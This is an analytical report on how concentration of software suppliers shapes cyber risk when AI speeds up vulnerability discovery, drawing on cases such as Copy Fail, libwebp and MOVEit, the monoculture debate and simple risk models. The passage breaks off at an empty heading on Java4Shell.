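# Concentrated software suppliers in AI-accelerated cyberattack and defense

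## Shared software, its flaws and its updates

Concentration in software supply is the degree to which organizations depend on the same few suppliers for the programs they run. A supplier may be a company, such as Microsoft, or an open-source project, whose programmers publish their code for anyone to read, use and change. For example, a hospital, a bank and a city government that all run Windows share Microsoft as a supplier.

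Concentration matters for security because all large programs contain errors. Some errors, called vulnerabilities or flaws, let an attacker do something the computer's owner did not allow, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. An exploit is a working method of attacking through a flaw, and a patch, or fix, is a change to the software that removes the flaw. The customers of a shared supplier run nearly the same code, so a flaw in it exposes them all, and an attacker who has built an exploit against one customer can try it on the rest. A single fix from the supplier can also protect them all.

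Much then depends on how quickly people find flaws and how quickly fixes reach the affected machines. AI has made finding flaws faster. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws on its own. By 13 November the year's count of publicly disclosed flaws had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler 2026, *Bugmageddon?*).

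### The life of one flaw

Linux is an open-source operating system that runs a large part of the world's servers. Its kernel is the core program that controls the hardware and decides what every other program may do. In 2017, a change meant to speed up part of the kernel's encryption code introduced an error. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) explains that the error let an ordinary user write into the page cache, the copy of program files that the kernel keeps in memory. An attacker could alter the memory copy of a trusted program, such as the one that switches a user to the administrator's account, and take full control. The file on disk did not change, so an investigator who later examined the disk might find nothing wrong. The attacker first needed a way to run a program on the machine, so the danger was greatest where strangers share a computer,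 as customers of many cloud services do.

The error had been in the code for more than eight years when Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, reported it on 23 March 2026. Theori had found it partly with its own AI scanning tool, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*. The kernel's developers reviewed possible fixes two days later and added one to the main version of Linux on 1 April, according to Centripetal's *CVE-2026-31431*. The flaw received an identification number on 22 April and became public, under the name Copy Fail, on 29 April. Within 24 hours, anyone could download a working exploit, and UCLA's security office was passing on reports of attacks. On 1 May the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added Copy Fail to its catalog of flaws that attackers have used. NHS England's *Active Exploitation of Local Privilege Escalation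 Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* rated further attacks as highly likely.

By then the fix was four weeks old, but it had not reached everyone. Most organizations get the kernel through a distribution, a complete operating system that a company or a group of volunteers assembles from the kernel and many other programs. The researchers confirmed the flaw in four competing distributions: Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat and SUSE. Each distributor has to notice the fix, adapt it to the kernel versions its customers run, test it and release it, and then each customer has to install it. FOSS Force (2026), a news site about open-source software, reminded its readers that distributions could still be vulnerable after the kernel was fixed. Tenable found that some major distributors had not released an update when the flaw became public.

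The distributors had little reason to single this fix out. On Saturday, 25 April, the kernel's maintainers gave severity scores to 168 Linux flaws, according to a count by a contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). Copy Fail scored 7.8 out of 10, and the others scored between 7.1 and 9.8.

The exposure window is the time during which attackers can use a flaw on a system that is not yet fixed. It closes when the customer installs the fix, however early the supplier released it. Releasing a fix can even help attackers for a while, since anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers suspect attackers of using AI to automate this comparison. Attackers also exploit some flaws, called zero-days, before any fix exists, so even a diligent customer has nothing to install.

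A supplier can get a fix to customers faster by preparing quietly before it announces the flaw. React, a toolkit for building websites that began at Meta, had a flaw that let a stranger run code on a web server without a password by sending it a specially written request. According to the project's own timeline (React, 2025), Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November 2025 and Meta confirmed it the next day. By 1 December a fix existed, and the React team began checking it with hosting companies and other open-source projects. On 3 December the team announced the flaw and released the fix together. Customers still had to hurry, because the GCVE vulnerability database lists a US government deadline of 12 December for action and records that ransomware gangs, who lock up victims' data for money, had used the flaw.

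The many parties that handle a flaw need a common identifier for it, such as CVE-2026-31431 for Copy Fail. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe a voluntary international effort that authorizes organizations, many of them suppliers, to assign these numbers and publish a record for each flaw. An authority can reserve a number early, but MITRE, the American non-profit that numbers flaws no other authority covers, publishes no record until the flaw is public. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the bodies that assign numbers do not help anyone fix the flaws.

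Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows 17,004 new vulnerability records in October 2026, against 4,235 in October 2025. Suppliers differ in how they number flaws, and the Linux project raised the totals in 2024 when it began numbering thousands of routine bug fixes, but that change came well before both of these months. Records rated "critical", the most severe class, grew faster than the total, from 304 to 1,610. Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. Google's researchers counted 141 that became public and were used in attacks between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Epoch AI's data show about 57,000 new records in the same eight months. It is hard for customers to know in advance which few flaws will matter, and Copy Fail's score did not indicate that it would be one of them.

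### Who has to act before a fix takes effect

Copy Fail stayed open on many machines because several parties had to act in turn to close it. The number of parties depends on how the software reaches its users, which happens in three main ways.

With customer-installed software, each user must update their own copy. A fix for Linux on a company's own server, for example, does nothing until the company installs it. This category also includes components that programmers build into other products, which add steps to an update. The React flaw reached websites largely through frameworks, which are larger toolkits that contain React's code. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-041* (2025), from the security team of the EU's institutions, therefore recommended updating the React packages and every framework that includes them. Next.js, one of those frameworks, had seven repaired versions, one for each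 release line still in use. A company had to know that its website used Next.js, find out which release line, install the right version and put the rebuilt site online.

Supplier-updated software runs on the customer's machine, but the supplier changes it remotely. Google's Chrome browser, for example, downloads new versions in the background, and the user only has to restart it. A company's administrators can delay these updates, and a computer that is switched off receives none. Most users get a fix without knowing there was a flaw, but a faulty update would reach them just as efficiently.

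A hosted service is software that the supplier runs itself, so one change reaches every customer. When Google repairs Gmail's code, for example, customers do not have to act, but they also cannot hurry the repair, test it beforehand or refuse it.

Many organizations buy a mixture of these under one contract. A company that rents a server from a cloud provider leaves the physical machine and the provider's own systems to the provider, but usually has to update the operating system and the applications it has put on top. During the React episode, several hosting providers applied temporary protections, but the flawed code remained in their customers' applications, and the React team told users to update at once and not to depend on the hosts' measures. Who must act on a flaw in a cloud service therefore depends on who controls the code that contains it.

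### Why organizations choose the same suppliers

The popular supplier is often the sensible choice for an individual buyer. One reason is network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. Colleagues can open each other's files, new employees already know the program, and other companies write add-ons for it. A popular supplier can also charge each customer less or spend more on the product, because a program costs almost as much to write for a thousand customers as for a million.

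Small firms also choose large suppliers for security. A firm with twenty employees cannot pay someone to watch for new flaws and install fixes overnight, but a large provider of hosted email can. Moving to such a provider may lower a firm's own risk while adding to the number of firms that a single failure would harm. SecurityScorecard's *Examining the Concentration of Cyber Risk* connects the advantages of modern suppliers to the concentration that follows. A speaker on Brookings' podcast *The guiding objective for addressing cyber risk* concluded that nobody can judge one organization's security in isolation, because its business partners use the same applications and cloud providers.

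Companies often come to depend on open-source components without deciding to. A programmer who needs to compress a file or read an image takes free code that already does it, and that code may rely on other people's free code. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites a 2026 report by the code-auditing company Black Duck, which found open-source components in 97% of the commercial codebases it audited, with an average of 911 per application. The audits were not a random sample, but the buyers of these applications can hardly have chosen the supplier of each component. Many of these suppliers are also very small, and a single volunteer may maintain a component used in millions of products. In a survey by the company Tidelift, which the newsletter also cites, 60% of open-source maintainers were unpaid, and 61% of those worked on their projects alone.

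### How concentrated the supply is

No one has a complete list of which organizations run which software, so measurements rely on partial data. Clare and O'Leary's *Managing Cyber Risk* covers 2,928 companies from the Russell 3000, an index of the largest companies on US stock markets, with data up to December 2023. More than 90% of the companies used certain technologies from outside suppliers. More than 1,000 supplier-technology combinations each appeared in over a tenth of the companies. The data came from the platform that ISS-Corporate, the firm behind the study, uses to calculate cyber risk scores. The platform relies heavily on what is visible from the internet, so it probably misses software deep inside a company's network.

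A broader scan found greater concentration. SecurityScorecard's *Concentrated Cyber Risk in a Global Economy* (2024) attributed 90% of the technology products and services it detected to 150 companies, and 62% to 15. The scan covered about 12 million organizations, according to the company's announcement. SecurityScorecard sells security ratings of suppliers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its figures also count products, which is a poor guide to how much losing any one of them would hurt a customer.

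Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 61% of what companies worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures published in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon took 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their joint share was also 61% in 2023, then rose to 62% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, as Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows. The market has meanwhile grown from $68 billion a quarter to $168 billion, so the same share now represents far more dependence on the three companies.

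A provider's share of spending doesn't measure the share of customers that one flaw would reach. Two companies that both rent machines from Amazon may run quite different software on them, while a flaw in the Linux kernel affects customers of all three providers.

### Competing products, one component

Counts of suppliers also don't measure concentration inside the products, where different suppliers may rely on the same code. A clear example is libwebp, a library (ready-made code that other programs include) for displaying images in Google's WebP format.

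In early September 2023 Apple fixed a zero-day that attackers had exploited with malicious images to install the Pegasus spyware on iPhones. Apple and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, also reported an error in the image library libwebp to Google, which repaired Chrome. Firefox has a different browser engine and owner, but it used the same library. On 12 September Mozilla (2023) released five repaired versions of Firefox and its email program Thunderbird, and warned that attackers were already using the flaw against other products. The Western Australian government's *Chromium WebP Heap-Based Buffer Overflow Critical Vulnerability* (WA SOC, 2023) also lists Microsoft Edge, Brave, the Tor Browser and the messaging program Signal as affected. Microsoft and Brave openly build their browsers on Google's code, but few Signal users would have guessed that a browser's flaw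 affected them.

The public record made it harder to see that these products shared a flaw. Google had filed it as a problem in Chrome alone. On the mailing list that Openwall (2023) hosts, participants objected that Firefox had it too, and relayed security researcher Will Dormann's question about whether Apple's and Google's vulnerability numbers described the same error. Another number followed, but the authorities soon withdrew it as a duplicate. SecurityWeek's *Companies Address Impact of Exploited Libwebp Vulnerability* describes how one company after another published its own notice. A company that did not use Chrome and trusted the original record would have done nothing, even if its employees had Signal, which was also affected, on their laptops. Splitting staff between Chrome and Firefox as a precaution would not have protected a company from this flaw.

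Larger cases have followed the same pattern, including the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a component that records what a program does, and Java4Shell, a flaw in the Java platform. In November 2026, *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Cisco, Elastic, Red Hat and Siemens had issued notices about Java4Shell. *How Java4shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations* (Silverman, 2026) explains that Java's reach is wide because companies and governments run so many of their own applications on it.

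A shared component can therefore turn one error into correlated failure, in which many organizations fail together from one cause. But the maintainers of libwebp also had to correct the error only once, and every product maker could take the correction from them. With a dozen independent image libraries, a single exploit would have reached fewer people, but a dozen teams would have had to find and fix their own mistakes. For any piece of shared software, does sharing mainly give attackers many victims at once, or does it mainly let one supplier protect all of its customers before attackers reach them?

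## The monoculture argument and its critics

A software monoculture is a population of computers that run the same software and so share its flaws. The usual warning against it is an analogy to farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if farmers plant the same variety everywhere. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, gives the example of the Irish potato famine of 1845–9, when the country's genetically identical potatoes died of the same rot.

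### The case against Microsoft

Seven security experts published the best-known version of the argument, *CyberInsecurity*, on 24 September 2003 (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They pointed out that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, so the same viruses could attack most of them at the same time. They also objected to Microsoft tying its programs closely to Windows and to one another. This made it hard for customers to leave, and it made the code more complex, which hides more errors.

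"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" called for government intervention that was as much competition policy as security policy. It proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or in an industry critical to society. Microsoft would also have had to offer Office and its other main applications on competing systems, or document its interfaces well enough for rivals to write replacements.

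Daniel Geer, the lead author, was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy with Microsoft as a client. He left @stake on 23 September, the day before the report came out. According to Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003), @stake said that it had not sanctioned the report and did not share its opinions. eWeek reported that @stake and Microsoft both denied that Microsoft had any part in his departure. Critics could also point to the report's sponsor, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included competitors of Microsoft.

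Other critics disputed the argument's reasoning. In Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Michael Gartenberg said that any popular operating system would attract virus writers, and that Macintosh users had regularly suffered from viruses when Apple had a larger market share in the early 1990s. This is a good reason to doubt that Apple's or anyone else's software was inherently safer. But a virus for one of several mid-sized systems would still have fewer possible victims than one for Windows, so this does not rebut the point about scale.

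In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, an essay from later the same year, Geer (2003) added that farmers can sustain a monoculture only with ever more energy and fertilizer. The nearest equivalent in software is the constant supply of patches.

### The arithmetic of spreading risk

To see what the argument depends on, suppose that 1,000 firms are split equally among k suppliers. In any year, each supplier has probability p of a disaster, in which attackers exploit a flaw against all of its customers before the flaw can be fixed. The correlation between any two suppliers' disasters is r, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together.

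The expected share of firms that suffer is p, however many suppliers there are, because every firm has one supplier and faces that supplier's risk. The number of suppliers changes only how much the share varies from year to year. The usual measure of this is the variance, the average squared distance from the expected value:

variance = p(1 − p) × [1/k + (1 − 1/k) × r]

To derive it, give each supplier the value 1 in a year when it has a disaster and 0 otherwise. Each value has variance p(1 − p), and the share of firms that suffer is the average of the k values. The variance of an average is the sum of the variances and covariances, divided by k². The k variances produce the 1/k term, and the k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to r × p(1 − p), produce the rest.

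Take an invented case in which p is 0.1 and the suppliers' disasters are independent, so r is 0.

| Firms that suffer in a year | One supplier | Four suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 65.61% |
| 250 | – | 29.16% |
| 500 | – | 4.86% |
| 750 | – | 0.36% |
| All 1,000 | 10% | 0.01% |

With four suppliers instead of one, the chance that every firm suffers falls from 10% to 0.01%, but the chance that at least some firms suffer rises from 10% to about 34%. An average of 100 firms suffer each year in both cases.

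Correlation between suppliers removes much of the benefit of having several. With a single supplier, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 300 firms. Four independent suppliers reduce it to 150, but four suppliers with a correlation of 0.5 reduce it only to about 237. At that correlation, adding more suppliers cannot reduce it below about 212.

When suppliers have unequal market shares, as they usually do, the sum of the squared shares replaces 1/k in the formula. This sum is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the concentration measure that *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) adopts. Four equal suppliers score 0.25, or 2,500 on the usual scale that ends at 10,000, and markets above that score count as very concentrated. A market in which one supplier has 70% and three others have 10% each scores 0.52, so its risk varies about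 as much as if it had two equal suppliers.

### When a smaller disaster is worth having more often

Supplier diversity replaces a rare large loss with more frequent smaller ones. If each firm's loss does not depend on how many others are hit, the average loss is the same with one supplier as with four. Diversity reduces the average harm only if total harm grows faster than the number of firms hit.

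Limited repair capacity is one reason a single supplier might lead to more expected harm than several independent ones. Suppose specialists can restore 100 firms a day. After a disaster at a supplier with 250 customers, the average firm waits about 1.25 days, and the firms together lose about 313 days of work. If all 1,000 firms are down, the average wait is five days and the firms lose 5,000 days, which is sixteen times as much work for four times as many firms. If each supplier has a 10% chance of a disaster each year, the firms lose an expected 500 days a year with a single supplier and about 163 with four independent suppliers, including the chance that several fail at once.

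But buying from four suppliers is only one way to reduce that loss. Doubling the number of specialists would cut the expected loss with a single supplier from 500 days to 250, and so would security spending that halved the chance of a disaster. A company that standardizes its software for compatibility without considering the queue for repairs after a joint failure will standardize too much. A company that diversifies pays for extra training and administration, and it benefits less if the products share flaws. Later economic work, such as *Software diversity for improved network security*, therefore allows for vulnerabilities that different products share.

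Some data suggest that harm grows faster than the number of victims. Geer, Jardine and Leverett cite an industry study in which the median incident that struck a single organization cost $77,200, while the median incident that spread to several cost $999,500, or 13 times as much. The spreading incidents reached only about eight further organizations on average. This is weak evidence for the model, because spreading incidents more often began at large companies, which probably lose more in any incident.

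Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of victims. Suppose all 1,000 firms hold a copy of the same secret design. Once attackers steal it from one firm, they gain nothing by stealing it from another. The secret leaks in 10% of years with one supplier and in about 34% with four independent suppliers.

### Whether a large supplier is safer

The model also gives every supplier the same probability of disaster. A large supplier may well be safer than a small one, but in the repair example its probability of disaster would have to be about a third as high to cancel the benefit of diversity. The firms would lose as many days with a single supplier that had a 3.25% chance of disaster as with four independent suppliers that each had a 10% chance.

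Geer and colleagues accepted in 2020 that large suppliers often defend better. An antivirus company with more users sees new malicious programs sooner, and Gmail can use data from an enormous number of mailboxes to learn to recognize spam. But they argued that large suppliers also attract more attacks. They imagined an organization that repels 99.9% of attacks. Its chance of repelling 459 attacks in a row is about 63%, and its chance of repelling roughly 4,600 in a row is below 1%. A small firm that repels 75% of attacks and faces one a year would gain by handing its security to this organization only if the organization faced no more than 287 attacks a year.

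That calculation treats every attack as independent. In practice, a thousand attempts to use the same flaw will mostly succeed or fail together, and one fix stops all the later ones. The calculation also counts a break-in at the supplier as a break-in at every customer. This is nearly true for some hosted services, where one set of computers holds every customer's data. With customer-installed software, attackers still have to reach each customer, and those who have already installed the fix are protected.

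Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, came to give more weight to the differences between computers that run the same operating system, such as their firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches. He used these differences to explain why the Storm worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet, infected only between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. However, Storm spread largely by tricking people into opening email attachments, so its limited reach is a poor guide to how far an attack could spread through a flaw that needs no action from the user.

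Geer, Jardine and Leverett also claim that large organizations fix flaws more slowly. In a sample of 300 enterprises, those with more than 5,000 employees took 47 days longer than those with up to 500 to patch half of the flaws that attackers were not yet using. But these enterprises were customers installing other companies' patches, so their delays may have little to do with the size of their suppliers.

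Geer and colleagues have stronger evidence on the size of the damage. In 2016 attackers flooded Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's address directory, with more traffic than it could handle. The attack disrupted 69 internet companies, including Netflix, Spotify and Twitter. If each had run its own directory service, an attack on one would not have affected the others. Geer and colleagues concede that such a system would also have been less efficient and less able to absorb heavy traffic, so each company would have been easier to knock offline.

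### Whether separately written programs fail separately

The benefit of several suppliers depends heavily on r, which engineers once commonly assumed was close to zero for programs written by different people. They relied on this assumption when they used N-version programming in safety systems. Several teams separately write a program for the same task, a computer runs all the versions together, and the system accepts the majority's answer. An error in one version does no harm as long as most of the others get the same input right.

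The best-known test of the assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification without discussing it with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random tests and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results was wrong.

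Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together, and on two of those tests eight did. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written at different universities failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. By chance they would have shared about two failures, but they shared 325, so habits learned at one university do not explain the overlap. When Knight and Leveson examined the code, they found that students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers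 round numbers. Others overlooked one of the two arrangements in which three points form a straight line. About half of the errors Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming was less reliable than the theory had predicted, not that it was useless. They tested one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines written mostly by inexperienced programmers, although the program by the most experienced one also shared several errors with others. Some proponents of N-version programming still attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson accused them, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, of misstating what the experiment had done.

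The shared errors would be more useful to an attacker than one would expect from the low failure rates. Random tests rarely hit the few inputs that break a program, but an attacker searches for those inputs and can then try them on every competing product. However, a wrong answer is not always a vulnerability, and two programs that mishandle the same input may still need different exploits. Commercial products often share code, as the libwebp flaw showed, and when they do, their failures can coincide far more closely than those of the students' programs.

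### Diversity inside a network and between networks

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that the usual warning about monocultures oversimplifies and misleads. They had earlier written up an October 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which wanted all its new desktop computers to run virtually the same software. Their report, in Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, separates attacks by what makes them possible. A configuration attack exploits a mistake in how a computer is set up, such as a password that nobody changed. A technology attack exploits an error in the software itself. A trust attack works because one computer accepts requests from another.

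Identical computers help against configuration attacks. Experts can work out one safe setup and copy it to every machine, whereas in a mixed network somebody is likely to misconfigure at least one. Schneier makes a similar point about cost, arguing that two operating systems need more expertise than one, and that a single system locked down by experts is safer than two maintained by less expert staff. The 2003 argument is about technology attacks, which Birman and Schneider agreed a monoculture makes worse.

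Diversity can make trust attacks worse. Computers on an organization's internal network usually trust one another more than they trust outsiders, so an attacker who controls one can often move on to the rest. If the organization runs four different systems, the attacker has four ways in. With the probabilities in the table, the chance of a break-in rises from 10% to about 34%, and any break-in may spread to everything, so the frequent small disasters in the right-hand column can become large ones.

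A company may be right to standardize on one product even if the country would be safer with several. Society benefits when companies use different products and a flaw in one company's software does not let attackers into another's network. A company that mixes products on one network gives attackers more ways in, and it benefits only if it can stop them from moving between products and keep working on the systems that survive. A rule such as the 50% limit in the 2003 report would have to apply to whole industries to do much good. Within a single government department, it could make a break-in more likely.

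Some sharing would survive any such rule. All web browsers follow the same standards because they have to display the same pages, so a mistake in the design of a standard affects every product that follows it correctly. The workshop report describes widely used standards as monocultures for this reason. It also warns about the software that lets one physical machine act as many separate servers, because an attacker who takes control of it gets all the servers at once. Cloud providers depend on this software, and their customers can't reduce that risk by running different operating systems.

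Birman and Schneider recommended that the Air Force go ahead with its identical desktops. They reasoned that configuration attacks were the easiest and probably the most common, so the Air Force should block them first and prepare for attackers to turn to technology attacks next. They admitted that the workshop had no data on how common each kind of attack was, so their ranking was an informed guess.

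### One product, many different copies

Their answer to the technology attacks that would follow was automatic diversity, which makes copies of one product differ in ways that matter to an attacker but that users never notice. Many exploits need to know where a certain piece of code sits in a computer's memory. If every copy of a program loads into the same place, an address that works on one machine works on all of them. With address space layout randomization, the operating system picks a new place at random, so an exploit that jumps to the old address lands on the wrong instructions and usually crashes the program.

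If randomization can place the code in any of 256 positions, an attacker who tries one address on a million machines will take over about 3,900 of them and probably crash most of the rest. Each crash also alerts someone to a problem. Randomization therefore makes one supplier's customers less likely to be compromised together, without requiring them to learn a second product. The supplier can still repair every copy with the same patch, so customers keep the main advantage of sharing a product.

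Microsoft announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would include such a defense. Geer, whose report had called for more than one operating system, described Microsoft's direction as a "total vindication" in eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). The vindication was at most partial, because Microsoft had accepted the danger of identical copies but kept its share of the market.

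Randomization has limits. It often turns a takeover into a crash, which still harms a hospital or an air force that needs its computers running. Its simple form moves a whole block of code by the same distance, so an attacker who learns one address can work out all the others in the block. Many flaws also have nothing to do with memory addresses. The Log4j flaw of 2021 let an attacker send a line of text that made the program fetch and run the attacker's code, wherever the program sat in memory. Attacks that insert harmful commands into a web page don't depend on memory addresses either.

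More thorough methods change the instructions themselves in each copy, but this makes customers' crashes harder for the supplier to investigate because no two customers have quite the same program.

### What AI does to the premises

AI most weakens the assumption that competing suppliers have their disasters at different times. When finding flaws took specialists months of work on each product, an error that two suppliers had both made might come to light in one product years before anyone noticed it in the other. A model that can recognize a kind of error can look for it in every supplier's code in the same week. This can expose several suppliers at once even if they share no code, as long as they made the same sort of mistake, as the students in Virginia and California did. AI therefore makes suppliers' failures more correlated even if their programs do not change.

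In the repair example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the expected loss with four suppliers from about 163 days a year to about 331, compared with 500 for a single supplier. Diversity still reduces the loss, but by half as much. Whether such a search does damage depends on who runs it, because suppliers can use the same model to find and fix the error everywhere before attackers do.

The size of the change is uncertain. The closest experiment tested AI at writing code, not at finding flaws in other people's code. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 23 AI models, using five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs produced, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million random tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance.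 Changing the model or the language did not eliminate the overlap. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson had judged that the specification caused none of their students' common errors.

The experiment also weakens the objection that diversity costs too much because everything must be written several times. AI agents produced the 48 programs more cheaply than separate human teams could have. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from these programs and let the majority decide each answer. The average number of failures in a million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. But the gain comes from running several versions side by side, so a firm that buys only one of four competing products, all written with the help of similar models,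 does not get it.

AI may also raise p, the chance of a disaster at each supplier in a given year, if attackers find flaws faster than suppliers fix them. Diversity would then protect less well against disasters at every supplier at once. With four independent suppliers, an increase in p from 10% to 30% raises the chance that all four have a disaster in the same year from 0.01% to 0.81%, and the chance that at least one does from about 34% to 76%.

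Birman and Schneider's advice assumed that attackers would prefer careless settings to errors in the code, because the errors were harder to find. Models make those errors easier to find, so an organization with identical, well-configured machines can expect attacks on the code sooner than Birman and Schneider did. Randomization has a similar weakness. It has worked partly because an attacker often needs a second flaw, one that leaks a memory address, before the first is useful, and finding two flaws took much longer than finding one.

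The model also assumes that p is the same for every supplier, however few users it has. Software with few users has had some protection because attackers seldom gained enough from it to justify months of work. A company that chose an unusual supplier got that protection as well as independence from the majority, and easier searches for vulnerabilities threaten both.

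## How AI changes which software attackers target

A simple model of what an attack costs and earns shows how much protection small suppliers lose when AI makes flaws easier to find, and which suppliers still account for the largest losses.

### The attacker's threshold

Suppose an attacker wants money and does not mind which firms it comes from. Finding a flaw in a product and building an exploit for it costs C. The market has N firms, the product's share of them is s, and the attacker expects to take v from each firm that runs the product. The attack is worth making if

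s × N × v > C

so the smallest market share worth attacking is C / (N × v).

In a hypothetical market of 100,000 firms, an attacker could earn an average of $10 per firm. For example, one firm in a thousand might pay a $10,000 ransom while the rest pay nothing. The whole market is then worth $1 million to the attacker. If finding and using a flaw costs $200,000, only products used by more than 20% of the firms are worth attacking. If the cost falls to $2,000, the threshold falls to 0.2%, or 200 firms.

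Suppose this market is now divided among 23 suppliers, of which one has half of the firms, two have 15% each and twenty have 1% each. Suppose also that every product worth attacking has a 10% chance each year of an attack that hits all its customers, and that these attacks are independent.

| | Attack costs $200,000 | Attack costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Products worth attacking | 1 | 23 |
| Firms hit in an average year | 5,000 | 10,000 |
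| Standard deviation | 15,000 | about 16,350 |
| Yearly risk for a customer of the largest supplier | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly risk for a customer of a 1% supplier | 0% | 10% |

When attacks become cheap, the average number of victims doubles, and all the additional victims are customers of the smaller suppliers. Year-to-year variation hardly changes because it comes mostly from the largest supplier, where a disaster still hits 50,000 firms at once. A disaster at a supplier with a 1% share hits 1,000. When attacks were expensive, a firm could remove its risk by moving from the largest supplier to a tiny one. With cheap attacks, moving no longer reduces the firm's own risk, although it still makes the worst year slightly less bad for everyone else.

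The model leaves out attackers' time. If an attack costs $2,000, the attacker makes a profit of $498,000 from the largest product and $8,000 from one with a 1% share, so an attacker who can run only one campaign at a time will start with the largest. Small suppliers then remain fairly safe as long as the more profitable targets outnumber the attackers. AI agents weaken this protection too, because one attacker can use them to run many campaigns at once.

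The model also assumes that all firms are worth the same. But a spy who wants one company's secrets, or a gang that has picked out a rich victim, doesn't care about a program's market share and may attack one that the company wrote only for its own use. Few companies are worth that effort at $200,000, but many are at $2,000.

How software reaches its users affects both how hard it is to attack and how much an attacker can gain. Attackers can get a copy of software that customers install or that suppliers update on customers' computers, and let a model spend weeks searching it for flaws without anyone noticing. They usually can't do this with a hosted service, because the program runs only on the supplier's computers, where repeated probing may set off an alarm. AI therefore probably helps attackers less against hosted services, but one successful break-in may expose every customer's data.

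The cost of developing an exploit falls again once a supplier releases a fix that attackers can study. Their earnings then depend on how many customers have not yet installed the fix. Suppose using the fix to develop an exploit costs $500 for a product with a 1% share. If half of the customers are still exposed, the attack brings in $5,000. If the supplier has already updated 98% of them remotely, it brings in only $200, which is less than the exploit cost. Remote updates can therefore protect a small supplier's customers even when exploits are very cheap.

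### MOVEit, before AI

Criminals were choosing shared products in this way before AI could find flaws for them. On 27 May 2023, during a holiday weekend in the United States, a gang called Clop began its main wave of attacks using a zero-day in MOVEit Transfer, a Progress Software program that organizations use to exchange large or confidential files. The flaw let an outsider send commands to the program's database and then copy the stored files. Progress announced the flaw and released a fix on 31 May, but by then the gang had taken files from a large number of servers. Clop threatened to publish the stolen files rather than locking its victims' computers.

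The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organizations and more than 90 million people whose data was in the stolen files. Many of these organizations had never bought MOVEit. The BBC, British Airways and the pharmacy chain Boots had employees' data stolen because their payroll provider, Zellis, used MOVEit. A list of Progress's customers would have greatly understated how many organizations depended on the product.

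MOVEit had a tiny market share compared with Windows or Java, but each server held files that were worth a lot to a blackmailer. Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware gangs for victims, estimated that Clop might earn $75 million to $100 million, most of it from a handful of large payments. That is an average of about $28,000 to $37,000 for each of the 2,700 victim organizations. At $30,000 per victim, an attacker recovers a cost of $200,000 from seven victims. A small market share therefore gave little protection to a product that gathered valuable files in one place, even when flaws were expensive to find.

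Investigators at the consultancy Kroll found signs that Clop had been experimenting with the MOVEit flaw since 2021. If so, the gang spent far longer preparing the attack than carrying it out, and preparation is the part that AI makes easier.

A similar episode in 2025 involved SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents inside an organization. Attackers used a set of flaws called ToolShell against copies that customers ran on their own servers. The flaws did not affect SharePoint Online, which Microsoft hosts. According to Al Bawaba's *Cisco Talos Report*, more than 60% of the incidents handled by Talos, the threat research team at the network company Cisco, in the quarter of the attacks began with an attack on an application open to the internet. The figure was under 10% the quarter before, and Talos attributed the rise mainly to ToolShell. The first known attack came a day before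 Microsoft's announcement, and most of Talos's cases followed within ten days of it.

### Java4Shell

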